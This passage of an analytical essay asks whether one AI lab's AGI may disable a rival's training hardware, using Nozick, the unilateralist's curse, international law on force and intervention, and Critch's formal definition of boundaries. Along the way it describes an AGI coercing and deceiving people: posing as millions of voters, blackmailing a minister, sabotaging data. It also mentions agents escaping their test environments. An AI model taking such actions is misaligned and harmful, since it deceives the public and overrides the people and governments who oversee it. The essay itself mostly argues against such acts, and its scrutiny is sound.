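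For similar reasons, McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor was legitimate, though illegal. Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers were expected to be away. The raid still killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, although McMahan writes that nobody was hurt. A's assumption that its own attack will injure no one could also be wrong.

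### Nozick on risk and further decisions

Robert Nozick offers a better argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks why a country may attack a neighbour that is about to attack it, but not one that is growing stronger and might attack later. He rejects the obvious answer that the attack is more likely in the first case.

Suppose a country's neighbour is arming itself, and experts from neutral countries estimate a 20% chance that it will attack within ten years. Most people think this does not justify starting a war. Now suppose the neighbour has instead built a device that has a 20% chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing. The neighbour is committed to using the device within a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick says the country is then permitted to attack, although the probability is the same.

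The cases differ in whether the harm still depends on another wrongful decision. The neighbour that is arming might never decide to attack, while the neighbour with the device has already done everything necessary. Nozick therefore suggests that people may forcibly prevent wrong decisions and "dangerous actions requiring no further wrong decisions", but may not prevent something merely because it makes a later wrong decision more likely.

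Nozick thinks residents may stop a nearby factory from using a very risky process, even if the owner means no harm and the process would be harmless if all went well. He thinks they need not compensate the owner. He admits that he cannot say exactly how much risk violates a person's rights. One possibility is to multiply the probability of harm to a person by its severity and set a limit on the result. But many believers in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates a right, so the limit could be no higher than the harm of losing a penny, and that would forbid almost everything people do.

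The two-laboratory case does not depend on the exact limit. A 20% chance of killing everyone gives each person a slightly higher chance of dying than one round of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver (about 17%). People may use force to stop someone who is playing Russian roulette on them.

### Whether B's system is like the device

If B's system could escape during training and start killing people, B is much closer to the neighbour with the device than to the one that is arming, because no human would have to make another wrongful choice before the killing began. This is the best moral argument for acting before the escape stage. Comparisons with ordinary weapons programmes are incomplete because a missile does nothing until somebody decides to launch it.

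B could reply that its engineers decide every day whether to continue. Nozick anticipates this and says a process can already be dangerous even if people must keep reaffirming an old decision. Letting a training run continue overnight would reaffirm an old decision, but connecting the finished system to the internet would be a new one. A's argument therefore works only if the danger arises during training. That is possible, since OpenAI's agents left their test environments in 2026 without anyone deciding to release them. But if most of the 20% comes from what B might do with the finished system, A must wait to see what B decides.

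Another reply is that the AI would make the wrongful decision, but this does not help B much, because the test concerns B's decisions and whether B can still control the danger. Someone who releases a tiger in a crowded street is responsible for the injuries that follow, even though the tiger chooses whom to bite. If the AI counts as a moral agent, it may share the blame, but B is still responsible for its own part.

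The argument still has limits. In Nozick's example, the probability comes from experts in neutral countries, while A's 20% is its own estimate of the danger from a competitor. The threatened country can also warn its neighbour that it will attack unless the device is dismantled within two days. A could ask independent experts to examine the training run and, if they agreed about the danger, give B a deadline to pause. If B paused, A would not need to stop the run by force.

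The argument also fails at the planning stage. Buying chips and hiring engineers endangers nobody unless B later decides to train an unsafe system. A might object that by then it will be too late to stop B. Nozick replies to this objection that people may have to let others become stronger, even if this leaves them less able to defend themselves later. His reply is easier to accept when people would probably survive the delay. If waiting would almost certainly kill everyone, A could argue that preventing those deaths outweighs B's rights, as with the child in McMahan's example. But A would still be wronging B, and the case for doing so would have to be overwhelming.

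For the same reason, the argument cannot justify a full pivotal act. It would permit A to stop a particular training run, but not to use force against everyone else who owns chips because of decisions they might later make.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far the argument has assumed that A judges B correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why this assumption is less safe when many people can act alone. Suppose several well-meaning actors can each do something that would affect everyone, and each acts if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. Some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them. Since one actor is enough, what happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

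If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is justified, the probability that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten actors each have a 5% chance of error and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This holds even if none of them is selfish or unusually careless. If all ten relied on the same report and made the same mistake together, the probability would be only 5%.

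As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors could share their evidence, defer to a law or a vote, or each demand a larger expected benefit before acting. An actor can also learn from the restraint of others. If nine governments could have disabled B's hardware and none did, A should suspect that it has overestimated the danger. This would not follow if A were the only one able to disable the hardware. But some of the others may lack the ability only because they judged such attacks wrong and never prepared for them, and their judgement should then still count.

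*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse does not inherently affect all agents. This is right, because an actor that allows for the curse can avoid much of it. But allowing for it is still a demanding standard for a laboratory that has spent years preparing to strike.

Another objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that it is unclear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the failures. Ellsberg is also a poor model for A, because he gave the public information and let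 it decide what to do, whereas A would decide for everyone.

The unilateralist's curse also counts against B. If ten laboratories can each release a powerful AI, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first. Supporters of pivotal acts are right to worry about this. But if each laboratory may also attack the others, the one that most underestimates the danger of attacking is likely to attack first.

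A joint decision that requires everyone to agree has the opposite weakness, because a single mistaken refusal can block a justified ban. The UN Security Council has this problem even though only five of its members hold a veto.

### Whether extreme stakes outweigh the risk of error

A could answer that a mistaken strike destroys some machines, while wrongly holding back could kill eight billion people. A 40% chance of an unnecessary strike might then seem acceptable.

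But high stakes also make mistaken strikes more likely. Suppose each actor will strike if it expects this to save at least ten million lives. It would then strike a rival whose system had only a one in 800 chance of killing everyone, and hardly anyone could be confident that a rival's system was safer than that. Each actor's chance of wrongly deciding to strike might rise from 5% to 30%, and with ten actors, at least one mistaken strike would be 97% likely. Some of these strikes would hit states with nuclear weapons, so the harm could go far beyond destroyed machines.

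High stakes are a better reason to get a second opinion than to act alone. If at least two of the ten actors had to reach the same conclusion independently, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall from 40% to about 9%. If at least three had to, it would fall to about 1%. Requiring three would rarely prevent a justified strike, because if the danger were real and each actor had an 80% chance of recognising it, at least three would almost certainly do so.

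A therefore needs a special reason to act alone, such as having only hours left or being unable to share its evidence without showing others how to build a dangerous system. Neither is likely at the planning stage, when A could at least show the evidence to a few trusted outsiders.

### Whether B could strike A

Any principle that permits A's attack must be one that A would also accept when others use it. McMahan makes this point about the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. The United States said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and used threatening language. Critics replied that all of this was also true of the United States, which would never have accepted that Iraq could attack it in preventive self-defence. Most people also believe that any threat from their own country is just and any threat to it is unjust.

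If A may strike because it estimates a 20% risk from B, then B may strike if it estimates the same risk from A. B might even have the better argument, because A's AGI already exists and could kill everyone without any further human decision if it is misaligned. B might also have no way of checking A's reasons for trusting that AGI.

Unlike B, A is also planning an attack, which makes it more like the enemy in McMahan's example who writes down his plans. If A's attack would be unjust, its planners may be liable to preventive force while B is still only doing research. Nozick also allows people to stop an otherwise harmless act when it is a planned step toward a wrong. A can escape this conclusion only if its attack would be justified, which B disputes.

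Each laboratory could then strike first for fear that the other would. Some lawyers reject all first strikes because of this danger. A could reduce it by letting neutral inspectors examine its AGI and by ruling out a strike without their agreement. Threatening B in the hope that it would back down could make matters worse, even if A were bluffing. McMahan holds that if someone makes a credible but unjustified threat and the frightened victim strikes first, the person who made the threat is mainly responsible and normally may not use force in reply.

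## Sabotage short of armed force and the rule of non-intervention

Much of what Critch calls forcible would not break any machines or injure anyone. For example, laboratory A's AGI might corrupt laboratory B's training data, or run a media campaign until B's government closed the laboratory. Neither is likely to be a use of force, let alone an armed attack. But a state that did these things to another state could still break the rule of non-intervention or infringe the other state's sovereignty. These rules bind states, so this section first assumes that A's government orders the operation.

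### Coercion and free choice

The usual wording of the rule comes from the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970). It bars states from intervening in one another's affairs "for any reason whatever", and from using economic, political or other pressure to make another state give up control over its sovereign decisions. Assembly resolutions are not normally binding, but governments adopted this one by consensus as a statement of existing law. The United States had called a similar 1965 declaration a political statement and not law, but made no such reservation in 1970.

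The International Court of Justice applied the rule in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, where the United States had armed, trained and financed the contra rebels. The court held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on a matter that the target state may decide freely. The United States said it only wanted to stop weapons reaching rebels in El Salvador. The court found that the contras meant to overthrow Nicaragua's government, and that helping them in order to coerce that government was intervention even if the United States did not seek its overthrow. A's good intentions towards humanity would therefore not make its operation lawful.

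In the same judgment, the ICJ recalled a 1949 case in which Britain had swept mines from Albanian waters without permission after mines there killed dozens of its sailors. Britain claimed a right to intervene to secure evidence. The judges rejected the claim, partly because such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States". That objection applies even more to a pivotal act, which only the state with the most advanced AI could carry out.

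B's government may decide freely whether to allow AGI research, because no treaty forbids it. Iran did not have that freedom over uranium enrichment when Stuxnet damaged its centrifuges, because the UN Security Council had ordered it in 2006 to suspend enrichment. Stuxnet is therefore a poor precedent for interfering with research that no one has prohibited, and it may have been an illegal use of force despite the order.

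The court called coercion the essence of unlawful intervention but did not define it. A state can coerce another with a threat, as when A's government tells B's to close the laboratory "or else". It can also do so without making any demand, by removing the other government's ability to decide for itself. States do this when they finance rebels or secretly alter the count in a foreign election, and the victim may not find out until later. Disabling B's hardware would be coercion of this second kind.

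A's government might reply that it acted against a company, and that the rule protects only states. That is reasonable if B was breaking its own country's law. But if B's government had chosen to allow the project, the operation would overrule that choice, and it would hardly matter that a company owned the machines.

### Force, intervention and breaches of sovereignty

One act can break several rules. The ICJ found that American attacks on Nicaragua's ports and oil installations were both an illegal use of force and an infringement of its sovereignty. Funding the contras was intervention, but not a use of force. Flying over Nicaragua without permission infringed its sovereignty even if the flights coerced nobody. Sovereignty is therefore the easiest of these rules to break, although the United Kingdom denies that it is a separate rule for cyber operations. Almost every other state that has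 taken a position disagrees.

The Lieber Institute's article on the race for AI discusses corrupting a rival's data. Corn and Jensen think that whether this is coercive depends on the intended outcome. It might be unlawful intervention if the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate what China does, or to deprive China of a choice the law protects. They compare sabotage to espionage, which no rule of international law forbids as such, and conclude that carefully designed operations might not break any rule.

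That conclusion helps A least when A's sabotage is meant to achieve the most. If sabotage delays B's work by a month, B's government can still let the work continue. A pivotal act has to make continuing impossible, for B and for everyone else. The more effective the sabotage is, the more clearly it takes away a decision that belongs to another state.

| Act by A's government | Use of force | Intervention | Breach of sovereignty |
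|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying B's chips | Probably | Yes, if B's government has chosen to allow the project | Yes |
| Corrupting B's data | Probably not | Perhaps not if it only delays B. Probably, if it ends the project. | Probably, though the United Kingdom would disagree |
| Secretly copying B's safety tests | No | No | Disputed |
| Threatening to destroy the chips unless B's government closes B | An illegal threat of force | Yes | Not unless A's government acts |
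| Refusing to sell B's country more chips | No | Probably not | No |

The last row rests on the court's ruling on Nicaragua's complaint about economic pressure. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and later banned trade with it. The court did not regard these measures as a breach of the rule of non-intervention. It gave no reasons, and many developing countries have long held the opposite view. Still, A's government would have a much stronger legal case for withholding its own chips than for destroying B's.

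A could not show that sabotage is lawful just by pointing out that states have often sabotaged one another in peacetime. In the early 1980s, according to Corn and Jensen, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that led to a major pipeline disaster. But what states do becomes law only if they believe the law permits or requires it. In 1986 the ICJ considered whether the rule of non-intervention had changed because many states had helped rebels abroad. It found that the rule had not changed, because those states had given political reasons and had not claimed a new legal right. Hidden sabotage doesn't change the rule either, because a state that hides what it does isn't claiming a right to do it.

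On Gill and Ducheine's account, if A's government corrupted B's data, this would fall short of an armed attack, so B's government could not respond with force in self-defence.

### Countermeasures

One such response is a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act by which a state tries to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the damage. Freezing a foreign government's assets is an example. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility, which it completed in 2001:

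- The target state must already have broken an obligation owed to the state that responds. If the responding state is wrong about this, it becomes the lawbreaker.
- The responding state must normally demand compliance first and offer to negotiate.
- The response must be proportionate and must not involve force.
- Its effects must be reversible as far as possible, since the aim is to restore lawful relations and not to punish.

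A's government would usually fail the first condition. Corn and Jensen consider whether China's AI research is an unlawful intervention that would justify countermeasures, and conclude that in most cases it is not. A state also may not take countermeasures against a breach it only expects.

Destroying chips would also fail the last two conditions. Interrupting a training run would come closer to meeting them if the chips and a saved copy of the system survived, because B could resume once its government had complied. But a worldwide shutdown could not qualify even then, because countermeasures may be aimed only at the state that broke the law, and most of the countries affected would have done nothing wrong.

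### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The breach that A's government needs might be something B's government failed to do. In the dispute over the mines, the judges found Albania at fault too, concluding that it must have known about the minefield and had not warned approaching ships. They held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. An arbitration that ended in 1941 concerned a privately owned Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage, although it did not own the smelter.

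This is a duty to take reasonable care, so a government that supervised a laboratory properly would not be in breach merely because something went wrong. B's government would be in a weaker position if it had seen B fail its safety tests and let the training continue. It could hardly claim the danger was purely domestic when the possible victims included everyone abroad.

A state usually breaks a duty to prevent harm only when the harm happens, which would be too late in the case of extinction because no one would be left to bring a claim. But some parts of the duty apply earlier. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river bordering Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental risk, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. By analogy, B's government might already be in breach during training if it had never required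 anyone to assess the danger. No international court has applied this reasoning to AI.

Such a breach would justify only a limited response. A's government could press B's government to have the system assessed, and might take countermeasures if B's government refused. A's government could not claim that the missing assessment entitled it to end the project.

The duty could also weaken the objection based on non-intervention. A state is not free to decide whether to meet its legal obligations, so there is a good argument that forcing it to meet them is not intervention. The other rules would still apply. In the 1949 case, Albania had broken the law and had to pay compensation, but Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines.

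### The plea of necessity

The remaining justification, necessity, does not require any wrongdoing by B's government. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that helped create the danger cannot use the plea, and one that does use it may still have to compensate those who suffer losses.

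The case that best supports A is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. Britain tried several ways to stop the oil from reaching its coast. When they failed, it bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. Like A, Britain destroyed foreign property to protect people who had no part in the venture. But the ship was already leaking, and it was not in another country's territory.

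Hungary was less successful when it argued that the threat to drinking water and wildlife justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build on the Danube. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is "certain and inevitable", but found Hungary's fears too uncertain. The court also found that Hungary had other ways to deal with the problems and had helped bring about the situation.

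On this reading of imminence, nine months' delay would not by itself defeat A's plea. The 20% estimate is a greater problem. A could argue that a peril is always a risk, so it need only prove the danger, without proving that disaster would follow. The Commission's commentary gives this argument some support, since it allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence clearly establishes the peril. If neutral experts had examined B's system and agreed on 20%, A would have a serious argument. An estimate from A's own laboratory about a competitor would not be enough, because the state that pleads necessity is not the sole judge of whether it exists.

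A's government would still have to show that nothing else could work. The plea fails if a lawful alternative would work, even a costly or inconvenient one, so the peaceful means that count against a claim of self-defence count here too. The plea would also be weaker if A's own threats had made B rush.

The plea also would not excuse a major use of force. It cannot justify aggression, and the Commission did not intend it to settle when states may take military action abroad. It might excuse interrupting B's training run in the last days before a well-documented danger became uncontrollable, but not disabling the world's computing for years, which would seriously harm essential interests of almost every state.

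### A company acting without its government

If A acted alone, it would not break the rule of non-intervention, but prosecutors in either country could charge its staff with computer intrusion or criminal damage, and B could sue for its losses.

As with an armed attack, the operation would count as an act of A's home state if the government ordered or adopted it. After militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's government adopted the occupation by approving it and keeping it going. General support might not be enough. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ did not treat everything the contras did as an American act, although the United States had financed and trained them.

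A's government could be at fault even if it neither ordered nor approved the sabotage, because it has the same duty as B's government to prevent people in its territory from harming other countries. If it knew what A was preparing and did nothing, B's government could demand compensation and perhaps take countermeasures. A's government might breach this duty before B's government did, because A was planning deliberate harm while B was only taking a risk.

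### Where influence becomes coercion

A's government may try to persuade others by publishing evidence against B, warning B's neighbours and urging B's government to close the laboratory, even if this is unwelcome. But some propaganda is unlawful even without coercion. The UN General Assembly's declaration requires states to refrain from propaganda for wars of aggression, which would rule out a campaign urging other countries to invade B's country.

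Covert influence is harder to classify. During the 2016 American election, Russian agents published stolen emails and posed as Americans online. *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* explains why these acts don't fit well into the usual legal categories. Lawyers have long understood spying to break domestic law but not international law, and intervention requires coercion, which may have been absent. Voters read what Russia wanted them to read, but they could still vote as they liked. Altering the vote count would have taken the decision away from them, and many governments say this would be unlawful intervention.

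A's AGI could run a campaign that falls between these cases. Suppose it wrote to ten million voters in B's country, choosing a different argument for each. If the messages were true and openly came from A, they would still be persuasion, even if they convinced nearly everyone. If the AGI instead posed as ten million citizens, ministers would no longer know what the public wanted and might shut B down to meet a demand that did not exist. That is closer to altering a vote count, though states have not agreed on when disinformation becomes coercive.

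Threats are easier to judge. If the AGI discovered a minister's secret and threatened to reveal it unless the minister closed B, that would be coercion, even if publishing the secret would have been legal. A also could not make its plan lawful by using threats to obtain consent. Under the law of treaties, a signature obtained by threatening a state's representative has no legal effect, and a treaty imposed on a state by illegal force is void.

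Wu argues that international law should look more closely at "paternalistic interference", meaning intervention without force that claims to do good, because self-interest often lies behind noble aims. A's campaign would invite this suspicion, since closing B would also remove a competitor. A could partly answer it by publishing the same safety tests for its own AGI and accepting whatever restrictions it wanted B's government to impose.

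## Whether disabling hardware crosses a boundary in the formal sense

International law binds governments, but laboratory A's AGI would be the one to disable laboratory B's hardware. If A's engineers wanted to build a rule against interference into the AGI itself, they would need a definition precise enough for a computer to apply. Critch proposed one in 2022 that expresses his idea of a boundary mathematically and measures crossings in bits of information.

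Critch prefers to start from boundaries rather than preferences because boundaries are easier to observe. An outsider has to infer what B wants from how B behaves, but can often see where B's premises end and whether something has entered them. A and B might never agree on whether an attack was good for humanity, yet still agree that it came from outside. Critch speculates that groups of living things therefore tend to develop norms of respecting one another's boundaries.

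### Critch's definition

Critch divides the world at each moment into four parts. For laboratory B they would be roughly these:

- The inside, which he calls the viscera, includes the staff's plans and the state of the computers.
- The active boundary consists of the features at the edge that the inside mostly controls, such as the messages B sends. These are B's actions.
- The passive boundary consists of the features at the edge that the outside world mostly controls, such as the messages B receives. These are B's perceptions.
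- The environment is everything else, including laboratory A.

He calls something a living system if its boundary approximately separates its inside from the environment, and if the inside and the boundary together make decisions that preserve this arrangement. A living system need not have cells or be conscious, so a company or a country could qualify.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher working on the idea, objected that both sides, or neither, might control some features of a boundary. For example, both sides control the traffic on B's network connection, because outsiders send it and B's filters let it through. Critch suggested assigning each feature to the side with more control over it, using a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

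If the separation were perfect, the environment would affect the inside only through perceptions, and the inside would affect the environment only through actions. Real systems leak, and Critch measures the leaks with two quantities:

infiltration = I(*inside*ₜ₊₁, *actions*ₜ₊₁ ; *environment*ₜ | *inside*ₜ, *actions*ₜ, *perceptions*ₜ)

exfiltration = I(*perceptions*ₜ₊₁, *environment*ₜ₊₁ ; *inside*ₜ | *actions*ₜ, *perceptions*ₜ, *environment*ₜ)

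I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Whatever follows the vertical bar is already known, and *t* + 1 is the moment after *t*. Infiltration is how much the present environment helps predict B's inside and actions a moment later, for someone who already knows B's present inside, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is how much B's present inside helps predict its perceptions and environment a moment later, for someone who already knows its present actions, perceptions and environment. Critch combines the values for all moments, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest.

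### A one-bit example

Suppose somebody outside B flips a fair coin, and a device wired to B's power supply turns B's machines off if it lands tails. Nothing inside B gives any clue to the result. Before seeing the coin, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether the machines will be running a moment later. Seeing the coin removes that uncertainty, so the infiltration is one bit.

Now suppose the coin decides only whether the outsider sends B a warning. B's staff read any warning and choose whether to switch off. At the first step, the coin changes B's perceptions, which do not count towards infiltration. At the next step, B's choice depends on the warning, but the observer already knows B's perceptions, so learning the coin's result would not help predict the choice. Infiltration is zero at both steps, even if B always obeys the warning.

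Exfiltration works the same way in the other direction. If B has privately decided whether to continue, and either answer was equally likely, a hidden microphone that picks up the decision exfiltrates one bit. If B chooses to announce the decision, exfiltration is zero. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* (2023) uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to show why people care about such leaks. Someone selling a used computer looks pleased with an offer, so the buyer, who notices, pushes the price down.

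Bits are a poor measure of harm, however. A single bit can determine whether B's laboratory survives, while traffic outside may shake the building and put thousands of bits into the position of its dust. The result also depends on how values from different moments are combined. If the strike takes up one moment in a thousand, the largest value is one bit but the average is a thousandth of a bit. The largest value seems better for measuring an attack, since destroying a laboratory quickly is no less serious than destroying it slowly.

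A worse problem is that the formula measures uncertainty about whether A will strike. Infiltration is one bit if A has a 50% chance of striking, about 0.47 bits at 90%, 0.08 at 99%, and zero if A is certain to strike, because there is nothing left to learn. A laboratory could reduce its measured interference by becoming more determined to attack.

One critic met a related difficulty when trying to apply the definition to Lenia, a computer simulation in which lifelike patterns move around. The result depended on which possible histories the critic included and how likely each was. The critic concluded that the definition should rest on cause and effect, meaning what would happen to a pattern if something in its surroundings were different. This approach would also handle an attack that is certain to happen. One would ask how B's machines would differ if a coin flip decided whether A attacked,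 rather than how likely A is to attack. The answer is one bit, however determined A is.

### Attacks through B's own network connection

Most cyberattacks act through their target's perceptions. Suppose A's AGI sends B's computers a file that exploits a flaw in their software and shuts them down. The file arrives through B's network connection, which is part of the passive boundary, so infiltration may be zero. In that case, the measure does not distinguish hacking a machine from sending it a warning.

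Critch's definition also includes a decision rule, which can separate them. The rule takes a system's inside, actions and perceptions and gives the probability of each possible next state of its inside and actions. The better it predicts what the system does, the lower its error. If a rule predicts perfectly, infiltration must be zero, because the rule makes no use of the environment. But infiltration can be zero even when a particular rule predicts badly.

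The malicious file has this effect, because "the machines run what B's engineers tell them to run" is a good description of the laboratory only until the file arrives. The description still holds when B responds to a warning.

This works only if people agree on which descriptions count as B's decision-making. A broader rule that included "the machines shut down when this file arrives" would also predict perfectly, and under that rule A would have done nothing to B except send it some data. Critch leaves the choice open. He intends a rule's error to show how well the rule describes a system, not how wisely the system chooses. Counting bits therefore cannot establish that a software flaw is not one of B's decisions. Somebody has to make that judgement, though most people would find it easy.

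### Consent

Critch uses the decision rule to explain why some crossings are harmless. He imagines two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material from one enters the other, so there is a crossing. But if Bailey's decision rule was still operating and led Bailey to open up, Alex has respected that rule, and the crossing is not a violation. Surgery on a consenting patient is permissible for the same reason.

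B could consent to a shutdown in advance by signing an agreement to stop if another laboratory built AGI first, and by installing a switch that A could operate remotely. If A then used the switch, the machines would stop because B had decided that they should stop on that signal.

Consent also covers only certain actions. In Critch's example, an electrician you have let in may repair your thermostat but may not rig it to send emails from your account. Similarly, if B let A's inspectors examine its machines, that would not give them permission to disable the machines.

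But a decision rule can also lead B to give in. If A threatens to destroy the chips unless B closes, B hears the threat through its normal channels, considers it and closes. Infiltration is zero, and B's decision rule has worked as usual. The same is true if A's AGI deceives B's managers into closing. Critch includes threats among the forcible methods he objects to, so his formal definition is narrower than his own account of force.

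A commenter on *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* suggests thinking of a boundary as a filter that its owner adjusts. On this view, manipulation can do harm by getting the owner to let in something dangerous. This describes the problem well, but applying it requires a way to tell manipulation from honest argument, and information counts alone cannot provide one.

The table applies the two tests to five things A might do.

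| What A does | Infiltration | Accords with B's decision rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns out B's chips with an electromagnetic pulse | Above zero | No |
| Sends a file that shuts the machines down | Possibly zero | No, unless the rule counts software flaws as decisions |
| Uses an off switch that B agreed to install | Zero | Yes |
| Threatens to destroy the chips unless B closes | Zero | Yes, though few people would call it consent |
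| Refuses to sell B more chips | Zero | Yes |

The refusal to sell could still ruin B. Critch addresses this separately, noting that a living system survives only if its environment is hospitable enough. A can make B's environment less hospitable without crossing B's boundary.

### Whose boundaries count

The pulse and the malicious file are violations if B is the kind of thing whose boundary matters. If companies, networks and states all count, as Critch's broad use of "boundary" allows, A's attack violates the boundaries of B, its computer network and probably the country whose government allowed the project. Burning out the chips is just as much a violation when B is planning as when it is training, whereas under the law of self-defence A's case improves as the danger gets closer.

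Davidad has a narrower purpose. His favourite formula at the time was "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", according to a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that he expects an AI could use such a rule to protect people from violence and pandemics, which reach them from outside, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

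If only the boundaries of sentient beings count, destroying an empty data centre may violate nobody's boundary, since the engineers are at home and unharmed. A system that killed everyone would violate every human's boundary. The choice of whose boundaries count therefore nearly decides the two-laboratory case by itself, and A has an obvious interest in counting fewer of them.

Davidad does not quite hold this strict view. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agreed with Chris Lakin, who collects research on the subject, that as a first approximation he meant the boundaries of beings with moral standing, mainly humans, but to some degree also animals, plants and perhaps institutions and nations. He also wants to forbid disrespect for people's autonomy, so B's engineers could complain that A had overruled a decision that was theirs to make. He does not think boundaries are enough,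 and agreed that clean air and water, among other things, would probably need their own rules.

Even the strict view gives A less freedom than it seems to. Disabling a computer that controls a patient's ventilator would harm the patient directly. A person's boundary may also extend beyond the skin. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein argue in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (2019) that the mind has nested boundaries at several scales, which sometimes include objects around the person. If that is right, a laptop that somebody relies on to remember and plan could lie inside that person's boundary. A strike on one data centre might still violate nobody's boundary, but a worldwide ban on advanced computing would be much more likely to violate someone's.

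Property and national sovereignty are harder to find by observation. A commenter on Lakin's exchange with davidad pointed out that they depend on law and custom and so vary widely from place to place. The commenter saw this as an advantage, because developers could build an AI to respect the boundaries that local law already protects. Under that rule, A's AGI would cross a boundary by disabling B's machines, since the law of B's country protects them. But the AGI would then be following a legal rule, and Critch had hoped for something that people could recognise without agreeing on law or values.

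B's own system might have a boundary too. An AI that had escaped, controlled its own inputs and acted to keep itself running could meet Critch's definition of a living system. On davidad's view, that boundary would matter only if the system had moral standing. If the rule protected every living system, A would violate a boundary by disabling B's system, even though that system was the attacker, so the rule would need an exception for defence.

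Another commenter, replying to Critch, thought that people had come to value boundaries for their own sake, as if they found cars so useful that they never got out of them. Because a baby acquires boundaries gradually and a dying person gradually loses them, the commenter thought it better to ask which boundaries would serve people in a given situation. A could use this argument to say that B's boundary is not worth keeping if keeping it means everyone dies. But if the AGI may decide which boundaries are useful, it is back to weighing consequences, and boundaries lose what made them attractive as a rule for an AI.

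### Whether B already crosses everyone's boundary

A might reply that B crossed a boundary first, by exposing everyone to a 20% chance of death without asking them. Critch mentions the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for human-subjects research, as a model of how a powerful institution should treat people. Researchers who follow it get people's informed consent before putting them at serious risk, and by that standard B is running an experiment on people who have not consented.

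The formula gives no clear answer, because the result depends on whether the count includes the future. While B's system is only training, running the machines doesn't change anyone's body or mind, so infiltration into other people is zero or close to it. But suppose B's system has a 20% chance of killing a particular person at some later moment, and the state of the system determines whether it does, while nothing about the person helps predict it. Infiltration at that moment is then about 0.72 bits.

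An 80% chance of killing the person would also give 0.72 bits, because someone who expects death with 80% probability is as uncertain as someone who expects it with 20%, even though the risks are very different. Replacing the probabilities with a coin flip, as for a strike whose outcome is certain, does not help because it would show that B's system could determine whether the person lives, but not how likely it was to kill them.

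Both short and long time spans cause problems. If only the present counts, B crosses nobody's boundary until the system is already attacking. If every possible future counts, almost any dangerous activity crosses somebody's boundary, including running A's own AGI unless it is perfectly safe. The commenter who raised property asked similar questions about the body, such as how much of a toxin one person may make another take in, and whether exhaled carbon dioxide counts. These are versions of Nozick's problem of how much risk violates a right, which Critch's formula does not solve.

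### Violating a boundary and dissolving it

Lakin distinguishes between violating a boundary and dissolving it, which accounts for severity in a way that a measure in bits does not. Injecting someone with harmless saline without consent violates their boundary, while injecting them with deadly poison dissolves it. Lakin thinks preventing dissolution matters more for keeping people safe than preventing violation.

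The difference also fits Critch's terms quite well. The old decision rule soon describes the system again after a violation, whereas a dissolution leaves no decision-making system for any rule to describe.

A single strike on B's hardware would usually be a violation by this test. B would buy new chips, and its staff would go back to making their own decisions. If B's system killed everyone, it would permanently dissolve every human boundary. The strike is a much lesser wrong on Lakin's ranking. But the strike would be certain and the catastrophe only possible, and the ranking does not include a way to weigh one against the other.

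A pivotal act would last much longer than a single strike. A commenter asked whether repeated violations could amount to dissolution, and gave three examples:

- someone forces a person to have harmless injections several times a day;
- thieves take things from a house so often that the owner cannot really accumulate any property;
- people enter a closed country so frequently that it can no longer enforce its immigration laws.

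A's plan resembles the last two. If its AGI disabled every new machine B bought, B could not function as an AGI laboratory, even if it survived as another kind of business. States would keep their governments and territory but lose the power to decide what computing to allow, much as the country in the example loses control of its border. Years of raids could dissolve a boundary even if no single raid did.

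### Boundaries around things that move

An AGI must find the boundaries before it can obey any of these rules. Critch's definition builds on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes two other sets independent of each other once its values are known. Roughly, an observer who knows everything about a cell's surface can learn nothing more about its interior by studying the surrounding fluid.

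Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents an objection by the researcher Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a model of the world consists of small regions of space at particular times, and a grasshopper might hop left or right depending on what it sees. A Markov blanket that encloses both paths includes empty air, while one that encloses neither leaves out some of the grasshopper. So no fixed set of regions contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else.

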